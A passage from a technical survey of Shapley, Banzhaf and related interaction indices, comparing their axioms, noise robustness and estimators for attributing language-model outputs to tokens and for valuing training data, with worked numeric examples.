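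Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended the repair to groups of any size. They called the results n-Shapley values, after the size of the largest group that receives a score. Here that size is k, since n already stands for the number of tokens:

n-Shapley value of S = Σ B_m · (Shapley interaction index of S and K together), summed over all sets K of m tokens outside S, for m = 0, …, k − |S|

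The factors B₀ = 1, B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6, B₃ = 0 and so on are the Bernoulli numbers, which make the scores add up. Linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom carry over from the Shapley interaction index. The formula gives the Shapley values when k = 1 and the Möbius coefficients when k = n. For "never" and k = 3, the result is 4/3 − 3 + 4/6 = −1, its score when it stands alone.

Bordt and von Luxburg also proved that if a model has no effects of groups larger than k, then n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor scores and Faith-Shap scores up to size k all equal the Möbius coefficients. In that case the weighted Banzhaf fit is exact for any p between 0 and 1, so its coefficients equal the Möbius coefficients too. The methods therefore differ only in how they assign the effects of groups larger than k.

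Raising k until no residual remains is rarely feasible. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover a function consisting of a single seven-way effect, using up to a million samples to estimate each masked output. They could reliably detect the effect but not measure it precisely, and small samples produced spurious effects of smaller groups.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal objected that subtracting half of each pair's score from the single scores can give those scores the wrong sign. In their example, each of three features adds 1 to the output, and all three together add a further c. The Shapley interaction of each pair is c/2, so the pairs receive 3c/2 in total, which is more than the c that the features add together. To keep the sum of all scores at 3 + c, each single score falls to 1 − c/6. (The paper prints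 1 − c/3, but the scores would then not sum to 3 + c.) With c = 12, each feature scores −1, although adding a feature never lowers the output.

Their alternative leaves single tokens out of it. For an explanation with groups of up to k tokens,

Shapley-Taylor score of S = a(S), if S has fewer than k members

Shapley-Taylor score of S = Σ a(T)/C(|T|, k), summed over all sets T that contain S, if S has k members

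The index follows from linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom, efficiency and one new axiom, interaction distribution. Under this axiom, an effect that needs all members of a group T must not add to the score of any smaller group, unless the smaller group has the maximum size k. In the example with c, each feature scores 1 and each pair scores c/3.

For the three-word review and k = 2, "never", "fails" and "impress" keep their stand-alone scores of −1, −2 and 2. The three pairs equally share the effect of 4 that occurs only when all three words are present, so the pair "never" and "fails" scores 4 + 4/3 = 16/3, and the other two pairs score −2 + 4/3 = −2/3 each. The scores again total 3.

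The Shapley-Taylor index is named after the Taylor expansion of Owen's multilinear extension. Weighted Banzhaf scores come from expanding it around the point where every probability is p. Dhamdhere and colleagues expand it around the fully masked input, stop before the terms for groups of size k, and assign the whole remainder to those groups. When k is 2, a pair's score is the average of its weighted Banzhaf interaction when p is the smaller of two uniform random draws. The average value of p is then 1/3, so the interaction of "never" and "fails", which is 4 + 4p, averages 16/3.

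They applied the index to a sentiment model trained on film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction for the negation accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the output. In another review, the opening "A" and the word "crisp" had an interaction of 0.48, although "A" alone had almost no effect. The model apparently gave "crisp" more weight at the start of a review, an effect that scores for individual words would not show.

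Tsai and colleagues raised the main objection to the Shapley-Taylor index, which is that a single token's score depends only on the input where it appears alone. The score ignores the token's effects in combination with other tokens, so the pair scores must account for all of them. In the three-word example, the Shapley-Taylor scores predict the output exactly for single words and for the full input, but they are off by 4/3 for each of the three two-word inputs.

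### Fitting single tokens and pairs together

Tsai and colleagues went back to the regression. They called a set of scores faithful if it minimizes

Σ π(S) · (v(S) − Σ e(T))²

where the outer sum runs over all coalitions S and the inner sum over all groups T inside S with at most k members, including a constant for the empty group. With the Shapley weights and k = 1 this is KernelSHAP. With the same weights and a larger k it gives Faith-Shap, and with equal weights it gives Faith-Banzhaf, the p = 1/2 fit of the previous section.

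For three tokens and k = 2, Faith-Shap happens to equal the n-Shapley values: −5/3, −8/3 and 4/3 for the words, and 6, 0 and 0 for the pairs. It is exact on the empty and full inputs and off by 2/3 on each of the six one-word and two-word inputs, while the Shapley-Taylor index concentrates its error on the two-word inputs.

| Scores up to pairs | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap, n-Shapley | Faith-Banzhaf | Weighted Banzhaf fit, p = 0.7 |
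|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.37 |
| never | −1 | −5/3 | −2 | −2.96 |
| fails | −2 | −8/3 | −3 | −3.96 |
| impress | 2 | 4/3 | 1 | 0.04 |
| never, fails | 16/3 | 6 | 6 | 6.8 |
| never, impress | −2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| fails, impress | −2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.89 |

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *The Weighted Möbius Score*, compare attribution methods by the weight that each gives to every Möbius coefficient. That works well here. For k = 2, all these methods count the effect of a single token or a pair in full, in that token's or pair's own score. An effect that needs t tokens, with t at least 3, enters the scores of its members and their pairs with these weights:

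| Method | Weight in a pair's score | Weight in a single token's score |
|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley | 1/(t−1) | −(t−2)/(2t) |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2/(t(t−1)) | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 6/(t(t+1)) | −2(t−2)/(t(t+1)) |
| Faith-Banzhaf | (1/2)^(t−2) | −(t−2)·(1/2)^(t−1) |
| Weighted Banzhaf fit | p^(t−2) | −(t−2)·p^(t−1) |

With four or more tokens, all four indices differ. If a name raises the output by 12 only when all four of its tokens are present, each pair of tokens scores 4 under n-Shapley, 2 under Shapley-Taylor, 3.6 under Faith-Shap and 3 under Faith-Banzhaf. Each single token scores −3, 0, −2.4 and −3, respectively.

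In the last column of the table, which matters for long texts, an effect that needs twelve words lowers the score of each of those words by 42 percent of the effect's size under n-Shapley, 13 percent under Faith-Shap and 0.5 percent under Faith-Banzhaf. The Faith-Banzhaf figure is for p = 1/2, which is a favorable case. At p = 0.9 the reduction is more than three times the effect's size, which is a strong reason to report weighted Banzhaf scores in the centered form when p is high.

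Tsai and colleagues tested Faith-Shap on a BERT model that classified film reviews from their first two sentences, using 4,000 masked versions of each text. In a review beginning "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" both had negative scores, but their interaction score was 0.818. The model had evidently learned the phrase, as the invented model has learned "never fails".

### What each axiom demands of the weights

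Tsai and colleagues' main theoretical contribution is to show which axioms hold for which regression weights. Linearity holds for all weights, and symmetry holds exactly when a coalition's weight depends only on its size.

A token that never affects the output scores zero, as the dummy axiom requires, if tokens are kept or masked independently of each other. Its presence then carries no information about which other tokens are present, so giving it a nonzero coefficient cannot reduce the error. Hammer and Holzman's constrained fit breaks this independence because it uses equal weights but forces a match on the empty and full inputs, and an irrelevant word scored 1/4 as a result. Independence is not necessary, since the Shapley weights satisfy the axiom without it.

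Among weights that are finite everywhere, symmetry and the dummy axiom leave only two numbers to choose, which amount to the chance that a given token stays and the chance that two given tokens both stay. If the chance for two is the square of the chance for one, the tokens are independent, and the fit is the weighted Banzhaf fit. If it is larger than the square, the weights are the same as those from drawing a new p for every input from a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions between 0 and 1.

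Efficiency requires infinite weight on the empty and full inputs. With finite weights, in some games a small error on the full input allows a larger improvement elsewhere. The weighted Banzhaf fit has finite weights for any p between 0 and 1, so it cannot be efficient. Faith-Shap is the only faithful index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. It is also the limit of the beta family as nearly all values of p fall close to 0 or 1, while a fixed p is the opposite extreme.

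Replacing efficiency with 2-efficiency leaves only equal weights (p = 1/2), which give Faith-Banzhaf. At any other p, merging two tokens can change their joint interaction with a third. At p = 0.7, "never" and "fails" each have an interaction of 0.8 with "impress", for a total of 1.6, but the merged token "never fails" has an interaction of 0 with it. The difference of 1.6 is 2p − 1 times the triple's effect of 4, just as the difference for single scores was 2p − 1 times the pair's interaction.

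All the indices in the next table satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Tsai and colleagues compared five of them, and the rows for n-Shapley values and for other values of p follow from the formulas above. "Best fit" means the scores are the coefficients of a faithful formula.

| Index | Efficiency | 2-efficiency | Recursive axiom | Interaction distribution | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
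| Shapley interaction | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Banzhaf interaction | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Weighted Banzhaf interaction, p ≠ 1/2 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| n-Shapley | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Faith-Shap | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Faith-Banzhaf | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Weighted Banzhaf fit, p ≠ 1/2 | no | no | no | no | yes |

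A weighted Banzhaf explanation with p = 0.7 therefore satisfies neither rule about sums. It is still accurate on the inputs the analyst cares about, and it satisfies the recursive axiom if the analyst reports the interaction index instead of the fitted coefficients. Both forms are currently used. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives a formula for the Faith-Banzhaf scores of tree models, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) expresses the weighted Banzhaf interactions of a decision tree as a polynomial in p.

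Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) raised two objections to Faith-Shap in *KernelSHAP-IQ*. First, its scores depend on the chosen maximum group size k, so adding triples changes the scores of pairs in a way that is hard to follow. Second, no one had expressed its scores for groups smaller than k as averages of discrete derivatives. Weighted Banzhaf scores in centered form avoid the first problem, because adding larger groups leaves the existing terms unchanged.

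Fumagalli and colleagues also weakened the case for Faith-Shap as the natural extension of KernelSHAP. They proved that pairwise Shapley interactions solve a separate weighted regression, and found experimental evidence that the same holds for larger groups. In this regression, the prediction for a coalition is the sum of its members' Shapley values, minus half the interaction of every pair with only one member in the coalition. For "never" alone, this gives 4/3 − ½·6 = −5/3.

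### An example with eleven players

Tsai and colleagues illustrate the differences with eleven people who can work on a task. One person alone achieves nothing. From two people up, each contributes 1, but every pair loses an amount q through friction:

v(S) = |S| − q · |S|(|S|−1)/2, if S has at least two members, and 0 otherwise

(They call the loss p.) They argue that a good explanation should give each person a score near 1 and each pair a score near −q. The table adds two rows to theirs, one for n-Shapley values and one for a weighted Banzhaf fit.

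| Scores up to pairs | Person, q = 0.1 | Pair, q = 0.1 | Person, q = 0.2 | Pair, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| n-Shapley | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 | 0.009 | −0.213 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 1.08 | −0.213 |
| Weighted Banzhaf fit, p = 0.7 | 1.003 | −0.100 | 1.003 | −0.200 |

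At q = 0.2 the Shapley-Taylor scores are all zero, even though a team of five achieves 3. The single scores are 0 because one person alone achieves nothing. The whole team also achieves nothing, because 11 − 0.2·55 = 0, so by efficiency the pair scores are 0 too. At q = 0.1 the index even gives pairs a positive score, as if people worked better together.

The Banzhaf interaction index has the right sign for pairs, but adding up its scores gives misleading totals. At q = 0.2, a person scores 0.009 and a pair −0.213, which suggests that forming a team can only do harm. For a team of five, the scores add up to 5·0.009 − 10·0.213 = −2.09 instead of 3. The 0.009 is correct as a person's average contribution to a random team, but it already includes the friction with about five colleagues, and adding the pair scores subtracts that friction again. The Faith-Banzhaf scores, which include a constant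 of −0.24, predict 3.0 for the same team.

The fit with p = 0.7 comes closest to the expected answer because it almost ignores teams of one, where the rule has its only exception. The example favors all the regression methods, though, because the game is exactly pairwise everywhere else. The Shapley-Taylor score of 0 is more useful for someone who wants to know what a person can do alone. In a second example, a family runs wind turbines whose average cost falls as more members join, and the first turbine is free. The pair scores were 0.07 for Faith-Shap and 0.09 for Faith-Banzhaf, but −0.12 for the Shapley interaction index and −0.29 for Shapley-Taylor, which both give the free first turbine a lot of weight.

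### From pair scores back to Shapley values

The efficient indices disagree about pairs and about single tokens, but they agree once an analyst folds the pairs back in:

Shapley value of i = score of i + ½ · Σ (score of the pair i, j), summed over all other tokens j

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) prove this for n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. For "never", Shapley-Taylor gives −1 + ½·(16/3 − 2/3) = 4/3, and Faith-Shap gives −5/3 + ½·6 = 4/3. The rule also partly fills the gap that Fumagalli and colleagues found. In a pairwise explanation, a token's individual Faith-Shap score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores, and the Shapley value and pair scores are both averages of discrete derivatives.

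The corresponding rule for weighted Banzhaf scores has p in place of ½. At p = ½ the two rules use the same factor, but applying it to the Faith-Banzhaf scores gives the Banzhaf value of 1 for "never" instead of the Shapley value of 4/3. At p = 0.7 the fitted scores give −2.96 + 0.7·(6.8 + 0.8) = 2.36, the weighted Banzhaf value. Applying the Shapley rule to the same scores would give 0.84, which is neither the weighted Banzhaf value nor the Shapley value.

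## Noisy outputs, limited model calls and the choice of weight, 2022 to 2026

The formulas so far assume that an analyst knows the exact output for every coalition. For tokens, there are usually too many coalitions to run. Another major use of these values in machine learning is scoring training examples, where even a single output is uncertain. The players are the examples, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained only on those in S. A low score suggests that an example is mislabeled or useless. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same coalition give different accuracies.

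### How much noise a ranking can withstand

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, scored 20 small photographs, five of them mislabeled, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out scores and 0.038 for Shapley values, so both rankings were close to random. For Banzhaf values it was 0.856. Training several models on each coalition and averaging their accuracies would reduce the noise, but it would multiply an already large amount of computation.

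They explain the difference with two examples, i and j, where adding i instead of j raises the average output by at least τ at every coalition size. Every semivalue then ranks i above j. The safety margin of a semivalue is the smallest amount of noise that can reverse such a ranking in at least one game. The amount of noise is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all 2ⁿ outputs.

| Value | Safety margin | With 20 players |
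|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | τ | τ |
| Shapley | τ · (n−1)/√(Σ 1/C(n−2, k)), summed over k = 0, …, n−2 | about 13τ |
| Banzhaf | τ · 2^(n/2−1) | 512τ |

(Calculating from the definition gives figures smaller by a factor of √2 in all three rows, which leaves the comparison unchanged.) Wang and Jia prove that no semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value. Noise does the most damage when it falls on the coalitions with the most weight. Changing two outputs, the one without i and the one without j, is enough to reverse a leave-one-out ranking of i and j. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, so it has no such weak points.

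The exponential gap depends on measuring noise as a total across all outputs. If each output can instead be wrong by up to a fixed amount, all semivalues have the same margin, τ/2. Lowering every output with i but not j by τ/2, and raising every output with j but not i by the same amount, cancels the difference between the values of i and j under any weights. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer the Banzhaf value when errors are independent or concentrated on a few coalitions, but not when they all shift the comparison between two tokens in the same direction.

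Suppose each of the eight outputs in the three-word example has an independent error with variance 1. The score of "never" then has the lowest variance as a Banzhaf value, at 0.50, compared with 0.56 as a Shapley value, 0.67 as a weighted Banzhaf value with p = 0.7 and 2 as a leave-one-out score. With 20 players, the variance is about 0.000004 for Banzhaf, 0.01 for Shapley and still 2 for leave-one-out.

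Banzhaf scores, though stable, were not always the most useful. When Wang and Jia trained neural networks by sampling high-scoring examples more often, Banzhaf scores gave the best or joint best accuracy on 11 of 13 datasets, though the gains were often small. On the photographs, accuracy was 64.2 percent with Banzhaf scores, 63.5 percent with Shapley scores and 60.9 percent without weighting. For finding mislabeled examples, Banzhaf scores were best on only 6 of the 13 datasets. This task was measured by F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 when detection is perfect. On a fraud dataset, the F1 score was 0.47 with Banzhaf scores and 0.65 with Shapley scores.

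### When another p is more stable

Li and Yu found that some other weighted Banzhaf value often gave more consistent rankings than the Banzhaf value. To explain this, they replaced the assumption that noise can take any form with a model called Kronecker noise. In this model, each example j has two random factors with mean zero, inⱼ and outⱼ. The error in v(S) is the product of inⱼ over the examples in S and outⱼ over the others. The variances of the two factors, V_in and V_out, and their covariance, C, are the same for every example.

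The error in a weighted Banzhaf value then simplifies to a product:

error in the score of i = (inᵢ − outᵢ) · product of (p · inⱼ + (1−p) · outⱼ) over all other examples j

Only the factors for the other examples depend on p. Each has variance

p² · V_in + (1−p)² · V_out + 2p(1−p) · C

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the p with the smallest variance:

best p = (V_out − C)/(V_out + V_in − 2C)

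If absent examples contribute more noise than present ones, V_out is larger than V_in and the best p is above 1/2, which gives more weight to large coalitions. If the two variances are equal, the best p is 1/2, in agreement with Wang and Jia.

Li and Yu go further than this derivation and measure uncertainty by the largest entropy that the whole list of scores can have under the given noise. They prove that if C is smaller than both variances, the weighted Banzhaf value at the best p minimizes this entropy among all semivalues, and that it is the only one that does when there are more than three examples.

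The choice of p can greatly affect the variance of a score in this model. With V_out = 1.5, V_in = 0.5 and C = 0, the best p is 0.75. With ten examples, the variance at p = 0.5 is then (4/3)⁹, or about 13, times the variance at p = 0.75. In simulations with these two variances and different covariances, the formula predicted the most stable p well. Li and Yu also fitted the model to actual training noise in two small problems with ten examples each. The predicted values of p, 0.526 and 0.534, gave the most consistent rankings, but this is a weak test because both values are so close to 1/2.

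Larger experiments used 1,000 or 2,000 training examples, a fifth of them with wrong labels. The value of p that gave the most consistent rankings was below 0.5 on 16 of the 20 datasets, above 0.5 on three and exactly 0.5 on one. The best p for finding the wrong labels was 0.05 on 13 datasets and at most 0.5 on the other seven. The table shows five of the 20 datasets.

| Dataset | Most stable p | Rank correlation there | Rank correlation, Banzhaf | Best p for wrong labels | F1 there | F1, Banzhaf |
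|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2dplanes | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.05 | 0.609 | 0.346 |
| phoneme | 0.85 | 0.783 | 0.588 | 0.05 | 0.492 | 0.382 |
| gas | 0.05 | 0.959 | 0.729 | 0.10 | 0.767 | 0.731 |
| letter | 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.05 | 0.552 | 0.467 |
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.581 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

On 2dplanes and phoneme, scores are most stable when they come from nearly complete training sets, but most useful when they come from nearly empty ones. A low p probably helps find wrong labels because a single label matters more when the model has few others to learn from. Li and Yu conclude that no semivalue is best everywhere. They chose each p in the table after seeing the results for 21 settings, so an analyst who must choose p in advance should expect worse results.

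Shapley rankings had correlations of only 0.002 to 0.325 across the 20 datasets, but these low values probably come partly from the estimators rather than from training noise. Each method had 400,000 training runs. With 1,000 examples, the Shapley estimator could average only about 400 marginal contributions per example, while the weighted Banzhaf estimator used every run for every example.

### What carries over to tokens

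Because scoring tokens involves no retraining, a masked prompt has the same log-probability every time if the analyst fixes the model, the baseline and the answer to be scored. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues treat this score as a deterministic function of the prompt in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026). Without randomness, the safety margin is no reason to prefer Banzhaf values. Scores do vary between runs if the analyst replaces masked words with randomly drawn ones, or has a commercial model write a new answer to each masked prompt. Repeating a few runs would then show whether scores vary more for nearly empty or nearly complete prompts.

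Li and Yu's theorem does not cover the strange behavior of models on heavily masked text, because that behavior is the same in every run. It is still reasonable to give less weight to inputs one trusts less. The low values of p that worked for training data do not suit text, because keeping one word in 20 leaves something that is hardly a text, whereas training on 50 of 1,000 examples still produces an ordinary weak model.

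Banzhaf values can also be more robust than Shapley values to irrelevant data, even when the outputs are not random. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, studied a classifier that labels a point by a vote among its five nearest training examples. They added a cluster of examples with random labels far from the test points. The added examples had Banzhaf values of zero and did not change the Banzhaf values of the original examples, but the original examples lost over 25 percent of their total Shapley value. The added examples can influence a prediction only when almost no nearby examples are present, and the Shapley value gives such small coalitions a lot of weight. Irrelevant text in a prompt could have the same effect if the model responds to it only when the relevant text is masked.

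In the same illustration, duplicating every example reduced all leave-one-out scores to zero, because the copy could always replace the original. Most of the nonzero Shapley and Banzhaf values stayed nonzero. Leave-one-out scores of tokens have the same problem when a prompt states the decisive fact twice.

An analyst can also change the output measure, for example from logits to probabilities. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) tested how rankings of training data respond to such changes. Banzhaf rankings were clearly the most stable on the Titanic dataset, but only about as stable as Shapley rankings on the Breast dataset.

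### Using every masked run for every token

Even with a deterministic model, scores vary between repeated estimates if the analyst can evaluate only a sample of masks. The direct way to estimate a Banzhaf value is to draw random coalitions, run the model on each with and without token i, and average the differences. Each pair of runs contributes to only one token's score.

Wang and Jia's estimator uses every run for every token. The analyst first draws a number of masks, keeping each token independently with probability 1/2, and runs the model once on each. Then, for every token,

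estimated score of i = mean output of the runs that kept i − mean output of the runs that masked i

This works because the other tokens have the same distribution in both groups of runs, so their effects cancel on average. Suppose four masks of the three-word example keep "never fails" (score 1), "impress" (2), all three words (3) and "fails" (−2). The estimate for "never" is (1 + 3)/2 − (2 − 2)/2 = 2. The same runs give −4/3 for "fails" and 3 for "impress". The true Banzhaf values are 1, 0 and 1, so four runs are far too few. Using each of the eight possible masks once gives the exact values.

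Wang and Jia thought that only the Banzhaf value had such an estimator. Li and Yu showed that the estimator works for any p strictly between 0 and 1 if the masks keep each token with probability p. It does not work for the Shapley value, because under Shapley weights the runs that keep a given token also tend to keep more of the others.

If the outputs are bounded, the estimator needs a number of runs of order

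(n/ε²) · log(n/δ)

for the Euclidean distance between the estimated and the true list of scores to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The distance is at most ε if each of the n scores is within ε/√n. The error of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, which gives n/ε². The logarithm ensures that the bound holds for all n tokens at once. Estimating each token separately takes n times as many runs. If it is enough for every single score to be within ε, the factor n disappears, so the number of runs hardly depends on the length of the text.

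Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, improved the first bound to (n/ε²) · log(1/δ) by treating the errors of all scores as one vector. Their bound applies to a close variant of the estimator, which divides by the expected number of runs in each group instead of the actual number.

The number of runs needed also depends on p. At p = 0.9, only about one run in ten masks a given token, so the mean of those runs is less certain. If outputs vary equally at both settings, an estimate at p = 0.9 needs about 2.8 times as many runs as one at p = 0.5 to be equally precise.

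Permutation sampling, the usual estimator for Shapley values, draws a random order and adds the tokens one at a time. For n tokens, one order takes n + 1 runs and gives one marginal contribution per token. With 200 tokens and about 4,000 runs, each Shapley value is an average of 20 contributions, while each Banzhaf value is the difference between the means of two groups of about 2,000 runs. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Wang and Jia found that Banzhaf rankings settled much faster than Shapley rankings.

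### When reuse is the worse choice

An estimator that uses more runs per token is not always more accurate. If a model simply adds up the effects of its tokens, each token contributes the same amount to every coalition, and one pair of runs, with and without the token, measures that amount exactly. The two means in the reuse estimator still contain the effects of all the other tokens, which cancel only gradually as runs are added.

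With m runs in total, the estimate from separate differences has a variance of about 2n/m times the variance of the token's contributions, and the estimate from reuse has a variance of about 4/m times the variance of the outputs. Reuse is therefore better when the variance of the contributions is more than about 2/n times that of the outputs. The three-word example is far above that limit because the contribution of "never" ranges from −3 to 5. The variance of the estimate there is 60/m for separate differences and 11/m for reuse.

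*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) proposes an estimator that does well on nearly additive models and also uses every model run to estimate every token's value. It fits an additive formula to the sampled outputs by least squares, coding each kept token as +1/2 and each masked token as −1/2. When the fit covers all 2ⁿ coalitions, the slopes are the Banzhaf values. Hammer and Holzman showed this in 1992, but Liu and colleagues wrongly describe their result as limited to yes-or-no games in which adding players never lowers the value.

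They compared the three estimators on decision-tree models, whose exact Banzhaf values are available. Each estimator had 20 runs per input feature. The table gives the median squared error as a share of the squared length of the true score vector.

| Dataset (features) | Separate differences | Reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (8) | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| Adult (14) | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.0006 |
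| Communities and Crime (101) | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD (241) | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

Reuse was the least accurate method on all eight datasets that Liu and colleagues tried. Its error was close to 1/20, the value the variance formula gives for an additive model with 20 runs per feature, so these models were probably close to additive. Adding random noise to the outputs made separate differences the least accurate method, because each difference includes the noise from two outputs. At high noise, reuse was about as accurate as Kernel Banzhaf.

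For a fixed accuracy and probability of failure, Kernel Banzhaf needs a number of runs of order n log n. The guarantee is

squared error ≤ ε · γ · (squared length of the true list of scores)

where γ is the squared error of the best fit divided by the squared size of its predictions, both over all coalitions. An additive model has γ = 0 if its outputs average zero, and the estimate is then exact. The three-word example has γ = 5, since the additive fit explains only a sixth of the variance. The median γ in the experiments was about 100. The formula has no constant, so outputs whose average is far from zero raise γ even if the model is additive.

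Kernel Banzhaf avoids much of this problem by following each mask with its opposite, which keeps the tokens that the first one masked. This cancels any constant in the output, along with all pair effects in the centered form, since (xᵢ − ½)(xⱼ − ½) has the same value for both masks. Li and colleagues prove, for a related class of estimators, that pairing reduces the average squared error whenever the product of the two outputs is positive on average, as it is in the three-word example, where the average is 1.5. Pairing suits the Banzhaf and Shapley values but not a weighted Banzhaf value at p = 0.7, because a typical mask then keeps 70 percent of the tokens and its opposite would keep only 30 percent.

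For other values of p, the analyst can draw the masks at that p and fit an additive formula with a constant, since the slopes of the best fit are then the weighted Banzhaf values. Kernel Banzhaf's extension to other weights is less promising because its error bound grows quickly as the weights become less equal. Liu and colleagues report that early experiments were also unpromising.

### One estimator for the whole family

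Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, combined regression with reuse in a way that works for any weights that depend only on coalition size. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a simple model f, either an additive formula or a set of decision trees, to the outputs of some masked runs.
2. Calculate the exact scores of f.
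3. Estimate the scores of the remaining error, v − f, by reusing masked runs, and add them to the scores of f.

By linearity, the two parts add up to the scores of v. The sampling error depends on how far v is from f rather than on the size of v. The third step needs runs that were not used to train f, because f fits its training runs too closely. The method therefore divides the runs into groups, corrects each group with a model fitted to the others, and averages the results.

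For Shapley values, the error was up to 11 times lower than with permutation sampling and up to 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP. For other weights, it was up to 390 times lower than with the best earlier method. But decision trees did worse than KernelSHAP when they had too few runs to learn from.

An analyst who has not settled on a weighting can compare several using the same model runs. In *One Sample Fits All*, Li and Yu (2024) estimate intermediate quantities that convert into any semivalue, including Shapley values and weighted Banzhaf values at different p. The memory use of their method grows with n², which is a burden for long prompts, whereas *Adalina* needs memory proportional only to n. While sampling, *Adalina* also learns a function that it can subtract from the outputs to reduce their size without changing the scores. Li and colleagues prove that this lowers the average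 squared error.

Testing such methods on large games requires games whose exact values are known. *Kernel Banzhaf* used decision trees for this. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) instead builds games from randomly chosen Möbius coefficients for groups of 3 to 40 players. The Shapley and weighted Banzhaf values can be calculated directly from these coefficients.

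### Exact values for decision trees

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests to a leaf that contains a number. Popular models such as XGBoost add up the numbers from many trees. The structure of the trees allows attribution scores to be calculated exactly, without sampling. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* uses the common convention that if a feature is missing, the tree follows every branch of any test on that feature and weights each branch by the share of training data that took it.

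Suppose a leaf contains the number 10. Half of the training data passed its test on age, and a quarter of those passed its test on income. The person to be explained passes both. With both features missing, the leaf contributes 10 · ½ · ¼ = 1.25 to the prediction. Knowing the age doubles this, and knowing the income multiplies it by four. The leaf is therefore a small game with values 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the weighted Banzhaf value of age is

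1.25 · (2 − 1) · (1 + (4 − 1)·p) = 1.25 + 3.75p

Each additional feature on the path adds a similar factor. The weighted Banzhaf interaction of a group has a factor like (2 − 1) for each member and a factor containing p for each other feature on the path. Summing over the leaves gives a polynomial in p for the whole model, and averaging it over p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value or the Shapley interaction index.

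The program computes this average by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which replaces the integral of a polynomial with a weighted sum of its values at a few chosen points. Two points are enough for the three-word example. "Never" scores −0.40 at p ≈ 0.21 and 3.07 at p ≈ 0.79, and the mean is its Shapley value, 4/3. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) had already applied the idea to single features, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* extended it to groups. For a tree that tests up to 48 different features on one path, 24 points give an exact result. In the experiments, 8 points were enough to reach the accuracy limit of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

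| Comparison | Speedup on a CPU | Speedup on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1.06 to 10.59 times | 1.84 to 6.95 times |
| Shapley interactions of pairs | 3.80 to 58.11 times | 0.43 to 6.65 times |

The tests compare the new method with TreeSHAP, the standard program for explaining tree models, and with its GPU version. On the GPU, the new method was slower than TreeSHAP in three of the 11 tests with pairs of features. For groups of six features, a Python version was about 1,200 times faster than an earlier program. The older TreeSHAP calculation also became numerically unstable in trees more than 32 levels deep, because it adds and subtracts very large terms. The new calculation multiplies positive factors and stayed accurate. XGBoost's developers have merged the CPU version into the library.

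The method of Witter and colleagues can also use these trees in place of a language model. A tree fitted to masked texts needs slightly different factors, because a missing token is masked rather than handled by averaging over branches. A leaf that requires three tokens present and two masked contributes its number times p³(1−p)² to the average output.

Averaging weighted Banzhaf values over any set of values of p gives a semivalue, but not necessarily the Shapley value, so methods that compute Shapley values this way depend on which values of p they use. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proves a similar result for its own estimator, which is an unbiased estimator of another semivalue because it weights coalition sizes differently from the Shapley value.

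Researchers have found exact methods for other models with a simple structure. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm takes time proportional to nk² for n training examples when k neighbors vote with equal weight. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) covers models that predict a number from the nearest examples, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) covers causal models. Both methods start from Shapley values and extend to other semivalues by changing the weights.

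### Leave-one-out scores for long prompts

At p = 1, the reuse estimator fails because every mask would keep every token. The direct method computes leave-one-out scores by masking each token in turn, which takes 100,001 model calls for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Liaw and colleagues estimate all the scores together, with a number of model calls that does not grow with prompt length.

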